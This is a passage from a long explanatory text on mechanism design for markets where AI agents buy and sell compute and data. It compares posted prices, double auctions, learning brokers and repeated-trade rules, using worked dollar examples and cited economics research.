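This weakness is why posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains. Suppose most of the gains come from many kinds of buyer-seller pair whose ranges between cost and value do not overlap, such as a $20 cost with a $40 value and a $60 cost with an $80 value. A single price lets only one kind trade. If costs and values are independent, this pattern requires most sellers to have high costs and most buyers to have low values, so that pairs with a value far above the cost are rare.

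Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, measured how the guarantee declines as the first-best gains shrink relative to the average value of the good to the seller. The best posted price secures at least 54% of the gains when they equal that value, at least 36% when they are a tenth of it, and at least 26% when they are a hundredth. A posted price is therefore riskier when sellers have good uses for their processors and trade adds little.

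They also proved that the best posted price achieves at least 73.8% of the first-best welfare, where welfare is the good's value to whoever ends up with it. Welfare guarantees make a mechanism look better than it is because they include value the seller had from the start. In the compute example, the first-best welfare is $66.67, and welfare would be $50, or 75% of that, with no trade. The posted price of $50 achieves 94% of the first-best welfare but only 75% of the first-best gains from trade.

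Relaxing the honesty requirement for one side raises the guarantee slightly. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) let the buyer make any offer at or above a reserve price. Honesty is still the seller's dominant strategy, and the rule guarantees 74.6% of welfare. The reserve protects against buyers who offer too little, though in the compute example any reserve from zero to $50 gives the same gains of $12.50. When both sides need only Bayesian honesty, the second-best rule guarantees about 89% of welfare.

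Another way around Hagerty and Rogerson's result is money burning, which lets the buyer pay more than the seller receives and destroys the difference. Babaioff and colleagues found in November 2026 that it helps only rules that are random and make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose a seller with zero cost meets a buyer who values the good at $48, or a seller with a cost of $52 meets a buyer who values it at $100. No price is acceptable to both pairs, so under a random posted price their chances of trading add up to at most 100%. With money burning, each pair can trade with a probability of 96%, provided that a zero-cost seller and a $100 buyer always trade.

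The last pair, the zero-cost seller and the $100 buyer, has an extra 4% chance of trading, which pays for the other trades. If this pair also had only a 96% chance, the buyer could pay $48 per trade and the seller would have to receive $52, leaving a $4 shortfall. In the additional trades, the buyer pays $100 and the seller accepts zero, which is just enough to cover the shortfall.

In the two narrower pairs, however, the buyer pays the full value of the block and the seller receives only its cost, so the rule burns the whole gain. The traders benefit only from pairs with wider gaps. Babaioff and colleagues built long chains of such pairs and found distributions for which money burning gives the traders a combined payoff arbitrarily many times that of the best posted price. But no dominant-strategy rule with money burning can guarantee a fixed share of the first-best. The distributions that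 favour money burning are also very specific, so a designer would need to know them well before accepting the waste.

### When the designer does not know the distributions

A new market for agents has little history, and its designer may know almost nothing about values and costs. A posted price is then the safest choice, because honesty, participation and budget balance hold whatever the distributions of values and costs are. A poorly chosen price only reduces the gains from trade.

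Choosing a reasonable price takes little information. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples*, recall an older result that if the median buyer's value is at least the median seller's cost, any posted price m between the two can achieve half of the first-best gains from trade. The gain from a trade is at most the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds m plus the amount by which m exceeds the seller's cost. The market realizes the buyer's part whenever the seller accepts and the seller's part whenever the buyer accepts, and each accepts at least half the time.

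Even one past observation can be enough to set a useful price. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that, if buyers' values and sellers' costs have the same distribution, a price equal to a single random draw from it achieves half of the first-best on average, or $8.33 in the compute example. If the distributions differ but buyers' values tend to be higher than sellers' costs, a price drawn from the buyers' distribution still guarantees a quarter of the first-best. A broker that wants a margin can draw two values, charge the buyer the higher one and pay the seller the lower one. When the two sides have the same distribution, this guarantees 7/24 of the first-best, or about 29%. A market with many trades can also learn its price over time.

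Take-it-or-leave-it offers suit a designer who knows less than the traders, because the agent that names the price uses its own estimates. If a seller in the compute example has seen only one buyer's value above its own cost and asks for exactly that amount, the gains average $11.11, compared with $12.50 if it knew the distribution of buyers' values. The guarantee for arbitrary distributions is much weaker. Deng and colleagues proved that if the side making the offer sets the price that would have earned it the most on its samples, the better of the two offer rules achieves at least 1/25.2 of the first-best, or about 4%. A designer who doesn't know which side should make the offer can toss a coin and keep at least half of that on average.

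The midpoint rule also needs no estimates from the designer, but both agents need accurate beliefs and have to settle on the same equilibrium. If they do, the rule produces $1.56 more in gains than a posted price in the compute example. If both agents instead reason only one step ahead, the gains fall to $8.33. The rule is not worth that risk unless the designer has tested the agents that will use the market.

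AGV and a profit-maximising broker's rule are harder to justify without data on the distributions of traders' values and costs, because both use those distributions to calculate payments or thresholds. Suppose AGV payments are calculated for sellers' costs of up to $100, but buyers know that costs never exceed $50. A buyer who values a block at $20 then has twice the assumed chance of getting it with any given report, and does best to report $40. It then gets some blocks from sellers who value them more than it does, so AGV loses efficiency, its only advantage over a posted price.

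VCG gives agents a reason to report honestly and makes trade efficient for any distributions of values and costs, but a sponsor without data on those distributions cannot tell how much it will have to pay. The subsidy equals the gains from trade, so it averages $16.67 per encounter in the compute example and about $52 if every buyer's value is $50 higher. The sponsor could cut the $52 to about $27, but only if it knew the lowest possible value and the highest possible cost. A sponsor with a fixed budget can run VCG until the money runs out, but it cannot promise the agents how long the money will last.

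## Bringing in more traders

The rules compared so far serve one buyer and one seller, so each trader's report strongly affects the price or the chance of trade. A double auction reduces that effect by bringing many buyers and sellers together at once. A broker that must serve one pair at a time can instead spread its budget over thousands of pairs and apply what it learns from some pairs to others.

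### Why each report matters less in a larger auction

A double auction collects bids from buyers and asks from sellers and sets a price at which equal numbers want to buy and sell. Suppose m buyers each want one block of compute and m sellers each have one, with values and costs again equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. The auctioneer sorts all 2m offers and sets the price halfway between the middle two. Buyers who bid above the price then buy from sellers who asked below it. With one trader on each side, this is the midpoint rule.

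A winning buyer's bid affects the price only if it is one of the two middle offers. When it is, bidding a dollar less saves the buyer 50 cents. But the more traders there are, the more likely it is that another offer lies within that dollar, in which case the buyer loses the block. If everyone else is honest, a buyer with value v does best to bid

2m/(2m + 1) × v.

With one trader on each side, a buyer bids two-thirds of its value, or $53.33 if its value is $80. With ten traders on each side, the same buyer bids $76.19, and with a hundred it bids $79.60.

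The other traders shade too, but competition still reduces shading as the market grows. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction*, proved for one version of the auction that the gap between a trader's bid and its true value is at most proportional to 1/m. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, showed that in any equilibrium of their double auction, misreports shrink at least as fast as 1/m and inefficiency at least as fast as 1/m². Doubling the market therefore halves the upper limit on shading and quarters the upper limit on lost gains. Lost gains fall faster because slight shading blocks only trades that would have produced small gains.

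A larger auction also increases the possible gains per buyer-seller pair, because it can allocate each block to whoever values it most. If every worthwhile trade happened, these gains would rise from $16.67 with one trader on each side to $23.81 with ten, and approach $25 as the market grows.

Adding traders improves posted prices much less. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* reports that the inefficiency of a posted price is on the order of 1/√m, where m is the number of traders on each side. A price of $50 attracts half of the buyers and half of the sellers on average, but rarely equal numbers of each. With a hundred traders on each side, one side typically has five or six more willing traders than the other, and those extra traders have no one to trade with. The posted price then loses about 5% of the possible gains,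 compared with 25% when there is only one buyer and one seller.

In these results, m is the number of traders who act independently. If one company owns half of the blocks for sale and lists them through fifty agents, it can still move the price by withholding some blocks.

### Dropping the last trade

An operator that does not want to depend on its agents finding an equilibrium can use McAfee's 1992 trade-reduction rule, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls the best-known escape from the theorem. Under this rule, honesty is a dominant strategy and the market never needs a subsidy. The operator ranks the bids from the highest and the asks from the lowest, and pairs them off for as long as the bid covers the ask. The candidate price is the midpoint of the next bid and ask, where the bid is below the ask. If every matched buyer and seller accepts that price, they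 all trade at it. Otherwise the operator drops the last matched pair, charges the remaining buyers that pair's bid and pays the remaining sellers that pair's ask.

Suppose three buyers value a block at $90, $70 and $10, and three sellers have costs of $20, $50 and $80. The two worthwhile trades would together gain $70 + $20 = $90. The third pair gives a candidate price of ($10 + $80)/2 = $45, which the $50 seller refuses, so the operator drops the second pair. The $90 buyer pays $70, the $20 seller receives $50, and the market keeps the other $20. This trade gains $70, which is $20 less than the possible $90. If the third seller's cost had been $100, the candidate price would have been $55, and both worthwhile trades would have gone through with nothing left over for the market.

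If the $50 seller asked for $40 to get back in, the candidate price of $45 would hold and the seller would sell at a $5 loss. The $70 buyer could get the block by bidding more than $90, but it would have to pay $90. In each case, somebody else's offer determines what a trader pays or receives. A market with a single buyer and a single seller has no other offers to use.

The missed trade soon becomes negligible. With a hundred traders on each side in the compute example, the last worthwhile trade is worth about $1.50 on average, out of total gains of almost $2,500. The operator's margin matters more. If the dropped pair's bid and ask differ by $1, the operator keeps $1 on each of about 49 remaining trades, or about 2% of the gains. That share shrinks roughly as 1/m, the same order the working paper gives for a rule with two prices.

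### Traders that bid at random

Economists had found in the laboratory that double auctions work well even with few traders. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with programs that made random offers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that programs with a budget limit, which stopped them from trading at a loss, realized almost as much of the gains from trade as people did, but programs without the limit did not. The survey concludes that the gains traders realize depend mostly on the structure of the market and little on the traders' skill.

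That conclusion depends heavily on the budget limit. In a market of AI agents, an exchange cannot impose this limit because only the principal knows what the block is worth, so principals have to build it into their agents.

The random programs also did not try to get a better price. Suppose a buyer's program keeps drawing bids between zero and its value, while a seller's program keeps drawing asks between its cost and $100, until a bid covers an ask. Even with only two traders, every worthwhile trade eventually happens and no others do. This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because neither program looks for its best reply. A strategic seller would wait for a bid close to the buyer's full value. Gode and Sunder's result is therefore good evidence that a double auction can work with unskilled agents, but protection against strategic ones has to come from competition or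 from a rule such as McAfee's.

### Whether compute markets are thick enough

A market is thick if many traders on each side deal in the same thing at the same time. Compute fits that description less well than its reputation as a commodity suggests, because a job may need a certain chip, in a certain country, from a certain hour, with all the processors in one place. If a thousand sellers were spread over 20 regions, five kinds of chip and ten starting times, each combination could have only one seller.

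Fluence's auctions for clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) illustrate the problem. According to its press release, carried by WBOC, the auctions launched with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries. The example lots include 176 H100 chips in South Korea and 1,024 of the newer B300 chips in the United States. A job that needs a thousand chips together can't use the Korean lot, so the sellers of these two lots hardly compete for it.

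Most compute is traded through private deals. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) describes the market as almost entirely bespoke, with clients explaining what they need and vendors quoting a price. Markets Media's *Ornn Compute Raises $33m Seed Round* (2026) reports that Ornn, a company that runs a compute market, complains of opaque contracts that buyers can't compare or leave. Ornn has a commercial interest in this complaint, but the complaint matches Salmon's account.

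Letting buyers bid on alternatives can thicken the market. In July 2025, Auctionomics, an auction-design firm co-founded by the Nobel laureate Paul Milgrom, and OneChronos, which builds exchanges, announced that they would develop a financial market for GPU capacity. Their plan uses a combinatorial auction, in which a bid can cover a package or a choice of packages. A buyer might bid for either an uninterrupted night on B200 chips or, at a slightly lower price, more hours on a larger number of H100s. Sellers of both chips then compete for the same job. Salmon reported in September 2025 that the two firms were hinting at an imminent launch.

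The Grid standardizes the output instead of the machines. Its exchange sells units of language-model output in classes such as "text-prime" and "code-max", each with a published minimum quality, context window, output length and response time. The cheapest supplier that meets the specification serves each request, so the buyer doesn't have to care which chip produced the text or where. But *Market Participants*, in The Grid's documentation, lists only The Grid itself as a current supplier, with several others to follow.

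Adding buyers does not make up for the lack of a second seller if the only seller has capacity for everyone. In the compute example, a seller with a cost of $20 asks for $60 whether it faces one buyer or ten thousand, so with ten thousand it turns away the 40% whose values are between $20 and $60. More buyers do help when the seller has only one unit. If it auctions that unit to ten buyers with the same $60 minimum, it misses a worthwhile sale only when the highest value is between $20 and $60, which happens in about 0.6% of auctions.

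### Futures and a public price

Futures exchanges are trying to give compute a public price. CME Group, a large Chicago derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). Each contract covers one month's rental and tracks an index from the data firm Silicon Data. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, complained that two companies could pay very different prices for identical compute without knowing which had the better deal, according to the Chinese news report *AI算力开启金融化时代* (凤凰网, 2026).

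CME did not get the approval it needed from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, in time for that date (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's chief, Terry Duffy, had already objected to the long review in August, pointing out that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). The exchanges Nodal and Architect were also seeking approval for compute futures in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

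These contracts would let firms insure themselves against changes in rental prices, but they would not help a seller find a buyer for a block that is idle tonight. That requires a spot market, where traders exchange compute for immediate use. A liquid spot market would also remove much of the private information that prevents worthwhile trades. If an agent can buy an identical block elsewhere for $45, it will not pay more than $45, even if the block is worth $80 to its principal. A seller that can get $45 elsewhere will not accept less, so neither side has much private information left that could affect the price. An index alone does not have this effect, because knowing what others paid last month does not give an agent another place to buy or sell.

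### One-of-a-kind datasets

A hospital's scans or a delivery firm's route records have one owner and no close substitute, so competition between sellers can't set their price, and an exchange can't turn them into standard units. Salmon observes that simpler, more interchangeable goods are easier to trade, and these datasets are neither simple nor interchangeable.

Extra buyers help when a data owner sells an exclusive licence, because the sale then works like an auction of a single unit. An owner that can sell copies to everyone is like a sole supplier with unlimited capacity, and keeps charging each buyer the monopoly price even as more buyers join. If only one firm's model needs the data, the market has just two parties, and the designer must again choose which property to give up.

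### A broker that learns from one pair after another

For such goods, a broker can still benefit from having many traders by serving pairs one after another. Computer scientists model this as T rounds. In each round, a new buyer and a new seller arrive, the broker offers the seller a payment and the buyer a price, and they trade if both accept. Each trader meets the broker only once, so its best choice is to accept any profitable offer. The broker starts out knowing nothing about the traders' values and costs and must learn good prices over the rounds.

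Researchers measure the broker's success by its regret, which is the total gain from the best single price, chosen with hindsight, minus the total gain the broker achieved. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Because the benchmark is a posted price rather than the first-best, even a broker with no regret could be earning the traders only $12.50 of a possible $16.67 in the compute example.

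Learning is hard because the broker usually sees only whether a trade happened, which is called one-bit feedback. If both sides accept a price of $50, their combined gain could be $100 or almost nothing. The broker can estimate gains by randomizing one of its prices. For example, it could pay the seller $50 and charge the buyer a random price between $50 and $100. A buyer who values the good at $80 would accept 60% of the time. Multiplying 60% by the $50 range gives $30, which is what the buyer would gain at a price of $50. The broker can estimate the seller's gain in the same way, using random payments between zero and $50. But each test risks losing a trade that would have happened at $50.

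### Balancing the budget over the whole run

*No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) lets the broker lose money on some trades, provided that it has broken even by the end of the run. This makes learning possible when values and costs can follow any pattern, a setting where a broker that has to break even in every round cannot keep its regret from growing in proportion to T. For example, the best price might be exactly $50.37, with many pairs able to trade at hardly any other.

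A broker with a reserve can pay the seller $51 and charge the buyer $49. It loses $2 on each trade but completes every trade that any price between the two would allow, so it doesn't need to find the exact price. Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm first builds up a reserve by charging buyers more than it pays sellers, then spends it on small subsidies like this.

Balancing the broker's budget over the whole run can also nearly double the gains. Suppose two kinds of pair alternate: a seller with no cost meets a buyer with a value of $49, and then a seller with a cost of $51 meets a buyer with a value of $100. Each trade gains $49, but no single price lets both kinds of pair trade, so a posted price yields an average gain of $24.50 per round. A broker could instead pay the seller $51 and charge the buyer $49 in about 92% of rounds, chosen at random. Both kinds of pair would then trade, and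 the broker would lose $2 each time. In the other 8% of rounds, it would pay the seller nothing and charge the buyer $49. Only the first kind of pair would accept, and the broker's $49 profits would cover its losses. The gains would average $47.15 per round, 1.92 times as much as under the posted price.

Narrowing the $2 gap brings the ratio closer to two, and Bernasconi and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed two. Let F be the average gain per round from the best single price, and suppose the broker makes a profit in a fraction a of rounds and pays subsidies in the rest. The profitable rounds gain at most F on average. In the subsidized rounds, some trades would also have happened if both traders had faced the higher of the two prices, or both the lower. These trades gain at most F on average for each price, or 2F together. In the remaining trades, the buyer's value and the seller's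 cost both lie between the two prices, so the gain is no larger than the subsidy. Profits from the profitable rounds cover all the subsidies, and those profits average at most F. The average gain per round is therefore at most aF + 2(1 − a)F + aF = 2F.

The doubling depends on how values and costs are correlated. In the alternating example, high costs always come with high values, which breaks the independence condition of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. In the compute example, values and costs are independent, and balancing the budget over the run gains no more than a posted price does. For any two prices the broker offers in this example, the average gain plus half of the broker's average profit is at most $12.50, so a mix of prices that breaks even also gains at most $12.50. A more complex rule could not gain more than $14.06, because the theorem already allows the broker to balance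 its budget on average.

### How fast a broker can learn

Jin (2026), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*, supplied the missing result on how regret depends on what the broker sees. The table gives the best possible regret rates for a broker that balances its budget over the whole run. The last column converts them to dollars per encounter for a run of a million rounds and a largest possible gain of $100. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful for comparing the rates but not for predicting actual losses.

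| What the broker learns after each round | Pattern of values and costs | Regret | Shortfall per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' figures | Any | T^(1/2) | $0.10 |
| One side's figure and whether they traded | Any | T^(2/3) | $1.00 |
| Only whether they traded | Independent draws from fixed distributions | T^(2/3) | $1.00 |
| Only whether they traded | Any | T^(3/4) | $3.16 |

The middle case, where the broker sees one side's figure, arises when the broker is also the seller, such as a cloud company that runs its own marketplace and knows its own costs.

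Outside money can speed up learning, but the gain is small compared with the subsidy. In *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025) proved that T^(3/4) is the best possible regret rate for a self-financing broker with one-bit feedback, and that a total deficit of order T^(6/7) lowers it to T^(5/7). On the scale of the table, a subsidy of about $13.90 per encounter would reduce the shortfall from $3.16 to $1.93, and a commercial operator is unlikely to pay that much.

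Ma, Song and Tong (2026) found in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* that a broker can reach the same T^(5/7) without outside money if its early profits earn enough interest. When values and costs come from a fixed distribution, an interest rate of 1/T per round is enough. At that rate, money deposited at the start grows about 2.7-fold by the end of the run, which would take about twenty years at 5% a year. Interest is therefore little practical help to a broker whose run lasts a few months.

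All of these rates use the best single price as the standard. To get the possible doubling, a broker has to match the best break-even mix of price pairs, and whether it can do so depends on how stable the market is. Ma and colleagues show that if values and costs can change in any way, a broker without interest can guarantee at most half of what that mix achieves. The mix is chosen in hindsight, so it can include early losses that profitable pairs make up for later.

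In a stable market the broker can do better. *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret of T^(3/4) against the best break-even mix if values and costs do not cluster too tightly around particular figures. Real compute markets probably lie between the two extremes, with long calm periods and sudden jumps when a new chip arrives. *Regret Minimization in Bilateral Trade With Perturbed Markets* (Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) gives an algorithm for such a market. Its extra regret is roughly proportional to the total amount of disruption, and it always guarantees T^(3/4) regret against the best single price.

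### Traders that try to influence the broker

These guarantees assume that traders do not react to the broker's learning. A new buyer and seller arrive in each round, and in the hardest cases the sequence of values and costs is fixed before the first round. An agent that returns has a reason to mislead the broker about the prices it will accept. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 per block expects to sell a hundred blocks, and the broker offers $50 for each. Refusing the first ten offers costs the seller $300. If the broker responds by offering $55 for the other ninety, the seller earns $450 more on those. The broker may not recognize a returning seller that uses a new wallet each time.

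Subsidized prices also allow the same sham trades as VCG. Whenever the broker pays sellers $51 and charges buyers $49, a principal with two wallets can collect $2 by trading with itself. The requirement to break even means the broker can't lose more than its reserve, but once the reserve is gone, the broker can no longer fund the subsidies that made learning possible. A broker that plans to lose money on some trades therefore needs to know who its traders are.

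## Trading repeatedly with the same partner

A broker that meets a new pair of traders each time can offer them only the current trade. If the same two agents meet every night, a trader with nothing to gain tonight may still pay to keep trading with the same partner, and such payments can cover the deficit that an efficient trading rule would otherwise run.

How much a trader will pay depends on its discount factor, δ, the value it places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. For agents that trade nightly, δ = 0.9 means that a dollar tomorrow night is worth 90 cents tonight. Interest over one night is negligible, so δ mostly reflects the chance that the partner will come back. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each night, δ is about 0.9.

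### How future gains pay for honesty tonight

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost in the compute example change every night, independently of earlier nights. The broker runs the VCG mechanism each night and also charges each side $8.33, whether or not they trade. If an agent refuses to pay, the two never trade again. The fees bring in $16.67 a night, the average VCG deficit, so the broker breaks even on average. Neither side's report affects its fee, so honesty is still a dominant strategy and every worthwhile trade happens.

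A buyer with no use for the block tonight pays $8.33 and gets nothing for it. From tomorrow on, it expects $16.67 a night from VCG and pays $8.33 of that in fees, which leaves $8.33 a night. Seen from tonight, those future gains are worth

8.33 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 8.33 × δ/(1 − δ) dollars.

This is at least $8.33 if δ is at least one half. The same is true for a seller with a cost of $100, and every other trader has more to gain tonight. Athey and Miller (2007) proved in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* that this threshold holds for any distributions of values and costs with the same range. The fee and the future gain per night are both half of the average gains from trade, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of those gains. Below one half, no other set of charges works, because if the broker lowers a charge in some encounters, it has to raise it in others,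 and the most reluctant trader then leaves.

A framework contract also covers the deficit with fees that average out, but it has to be binding. Here the threat of losing the partner enforces payment in place of a court. The threat is strong even for traders that are not very patient: with δ at 0.9, the relationship from tomorrow on is worth $75 to a buyer, nine times tonight's fee.

### What the broker has to absorb

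The broker breaks even only on average. Its nightly gains and losses add up like the steps of a random walk, so its balance eventually passes any limit in one direction or the other. In the compute example, the typical imbalance is about $240 after a hundred nights and about $2,400 after ten thousand. Athey and Miller doubt that any real institution would accept this.

Without a broker, the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays each night. If honest reporting must also be each trader's best choice whatever the other's value, efficient trade is impossible, however patient the traders are. The VCG deficit equals the gain from trade, so the extra charges on the two traders must add up to that gain in every encounter. But to keep both honest, the buyer's charge can depend only on the seller's report and the seller's charge only on the buyer's report, and charges restricted in this way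 cannot always add up to the gain.

For example, two buyers might have values of $80 and $40, and two sellers might have costs of $20 and $60. If the $80 buyer meets the $20 seller and the $40 buyer meets the $60 seller, the gains are $60 and zero, for a total of $60. If they swap partners, each pair gains $20, for a total of $40. Each trader's report triggers the same charge on its partner in both cases, so the total charges must be equal and can't match the total gains in both.

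Promises about the future don't help, because the total future gain is fixed if trade is to stay efficient. Anything promised to one side therefore comes out of the other side's share, just as a payment would. Athey and Miller computed the best rules under these constraints for various distributions and often found that no rule did better than a posted price repeated every night. When another rule did better, the improvement was very small. In the compute example, even extremely patient partners can do no better than the $50 posted price, which gives them 75% of the gains.

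### A credit line with limits

The two traders can share a limited credit line, rather than having unlimited credit or none. Athey and Miller's version charges no interest, has upper and lower limits, and requires the traders to put up collateral. What the traders do each night depends on the balance. In the compute example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the rule works as follows.

When the account holds less than $77, the traders skip some worthwhile trades so that the balance cannot fall further. Between $77 and $443 they make every worthwhile trade and pay money in on average. Between $443 and $741 they still make every worthwhile trade, but take money out on average. Above $741 they withdraw a fixed sum and do not trade that night. A trader whose report would move the account between the two middle ranges could expect a different income afterwards, which would give it a reason to lie.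 A large extra deposit or withdrawal at the crossing cancels that difference. The account is in the lowest or highest range, where worthwhile trades fail, on less than 3% of nights.

| Discount factor | Share of first-best gains | Average balance | Largest balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 90.1% | $170 | $265 |
| 0.80 | 93.0% | $202 | $321 |
| 0.90 | 96.7% | $281 | $465 |
| 0.95 | 98.9% | $430 | $752 |
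| 0.99 | 99.998% | $1,588 | $3,051 |

The average balance is also the collateral the traders need. A second version of the account lets them make every worthwhile trade, but it works only if the discount factor is at least 0.93, and at 0.95 the balance can reach $2,969. For most partners, the last 1% of the gains would not justify tying up four times as much money. For agents that trade data for a few cents, every dollar figure is about a thousand times smaller, and the collateral is less than a dollar.

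Athey and Miller assume that the two traders do not cheat the bank together, for example by withdrawing the maximum every night. Two wallets with one owner would do that. Collateral limits the damage because the pair can never withdraw more than it has pledged, but the broker that extends unlimited credit has no such protection.

### When honesty only has to be best on average

Patient traders can trade with full efficiency and no broker if honesty only has to be each trader's best choice on average, given that the other is honest. The AGV rule balances the budget every night, but a buyer with no use for the block expects to lose $8.33 that night. If the buyer and seller meet every night, that buyer also expects to gain $8.33 on each later night, so it stays if its discount factor is at least one half, the same threshold as before.

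This assumes that each side decides whether to stay before it learns the other's value. A seller with a cost just below $100 that meets a buyer with a slightly higher value must sell the block for about $25, losing almost $75. It will accept this loss only if its future gains are worth $75, which requires a discount factor of 0.9.

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, point out that when both sides know which trade is the last, that trade is a one-off and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. No rule can then be efficient to the end while also being budget-balanced and acceptable to both sides every night. For the last trades to be efficient, either a third party has to finance them or a contract has to force them.

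Athey and Miller's other objection is that Bayesian honesty requires each side to learn nothing about the other's current value before it reports. To guarantee this, a platform would have to collect the reports simultaneously and prevent spying. Anonymity would make spying harder, but traders would also know less about how likely each of their partner's possible values is, and the payments depend on those probabilities. A leak seems more likely than not when AI agents talk freely before they trade.

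*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) identifies exactly when trade can be efficient with a balanced budget and voluntary participation in every period. It also studies a more realistic broker, which can quit whenever it expects to lose money from then on. A simple scheme works for this broker. Each night both traders pay a fee based on their values the night before, and the broker then runs VCG. When values change independently every night, the fee is a fixed amount, such as the $8.33 above.

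Lamba proved that if Bayesian honesty is enough, such a broker is unnecessary because the two traders can reach the same efficient outcome by paying each other directly. The broker is useful if one side might learn the other's current value. VCG payments keep both sides honest even then, but efficient trade is impossible without a broker. A broker is therefore worth paying for mainly where leaks are likely. The right to walk away protects the broker from expected future losses, but a run of bad luck can still use up its reserves.

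### Values that persist

The analysis so far assumes that a firm's need for processors one night is unrelated to its need the next. But a firm that has no use for extra processors tonight probably won't need them tomorrow either. Skrzypacz and Toikka found a general condition for efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade in a lasting relationship. Such trade is possible only if the total gains that the most pessimistic possible buyer expects at the start, plus those that the most pessimistic possible seller expects, are at least as large as the total gains that an outsider would expect. If the sum is smaller, the difference is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

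In their simplest example, a trader's value stays the same from one period to the next unless it is replaced by a fresh draw, which happens with probability ρ. For an unlimited number of periods, the condition becomes

√(ρ_B × ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,

where ρ_B and ρ_S are the probabilities for the buyer and the seller. When both are one, this is again the threshold of one half. At a discount factor of 0.9, both values must change at least once every nine nights on average. If they change only once in twenty, efficient trade in the compute example needs a subsidy of $6.32 a night. If they never change, the relationship is a single trade repeated, and the full deficit of $16.67 a night returns. One side can make up for the other: if the buyer's value changes every night, the seller's cost needs to change only about once in 80.

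Persistence hurts because a buyer that admits to a high value tonight also reveals something about its value for weeks, so it needs a larger reward to tell the truth. Values that swing back help. Suppose two agents trade on just two nights, and a firm with a low value on the first night has a correspondingly high one on the second, perhaps because its large job starts then. The traders who expect the least are those at $50, and each expects total gains of $12.50 a night. Together that is $25 a night, well above the required $16.67. If the two nights were independent, the pair would meet the condition only with a discount factor of exactly one.

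Persistence also gives buyers a reason to misreport under the AGV payments. Part of a buyer's payment depends on its own report and is averaged over all possible seller costs. For a buyer that truthfully reports a value of $80, this part is $32. If the seller's cost was $20 last night and has almost certainly not changed, the buyer can report just over $20, still get the block and pay about $2 instead. Basing the payment on the seller's last report would stop this, but the seller could then influence tonight's payment through last night's report.

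Athey and Segal (2007), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, solve this problem for a wide class of repeated decisions and list the allocation of computing capacity as one use. Each agent is paid the change that its latest report causes in the other side's expected present and future gains, so it weighs those gains as its own. If the agent reports honestly, this payment averages zero, whatever the other side has reported before. The other side can therefore fund the payment without being able to influence its average, and the budget balances. Both traders will also stay in every period if they are patient enough and their values do not persist too long.

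### Why faster trading is not the same as patience

An agent that trades every second seems to be extremely patient, since it barely discounts the next second. But its value barely changes in a second either. If values change at random moments, at average rates λ_B and λ_S, and the traders discount the future at a rate r, Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition for very frequent trading becomes

√(λ_B × λ_S) ≥ r.

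Suppose the two sides discount the future only because their relationship may end, and their values change at the same rate. Efficient trade then requires each value to change at least once on average before the relationship ends. More frequent trading makes efficient trade easier to achieve, but it cannot remove this requirement. If each value changes once every ten days on average and the relationship lasts five days on average, efficient trade is impossible even with one trade a second, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. It would be possible if the relationship lasted fifty days. The designer of a market for fast agents should therefore consider how often the agents' circumstances change rather than the number of trades.

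A buyer may also know privately whether its values will be mostly high or mostly low, even if they are independent from night to night. In the worst case that Skrzypacz and Toikka consider, the chance of a value falls steadily to zero at $100, so a low-value buyer's average value is $33. Under VCG it expects to gain $8.33 a night, exactly the fee. Nothing is left over to make up for a bad first night, so it would refuse to join at any discount factor below one. Patience helps only if even the most pessimistic trader expects to gain more from the relationship than it pays in fees.

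With bell-shaped distributions, which have no lowest or highest value, full efficiency needs a subsidy as large as the gains from trade, because a buyer's value could start so far below average that it would take almost forever to recover. Such buyers are very rare, so a rule that permanently ends trade with them loses little, and patient traders can use it to get arbitrarily close to the first-best. More frequent trading does not have the same effect, and some loss remains however often they trade.

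The best rule in that setting allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by some margin, as the second-best rule for a single trade does. The margin shrinks over time and eventually disappears if the private information at the start is about the current value, but it grows if that information is about a trader's long-run average. New partners who don't know each other's current needs should therefore see their largest losses from missed trades early, while those losses may grow for partners who don't know each other's usual needs.

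### Agents that choose when to appear

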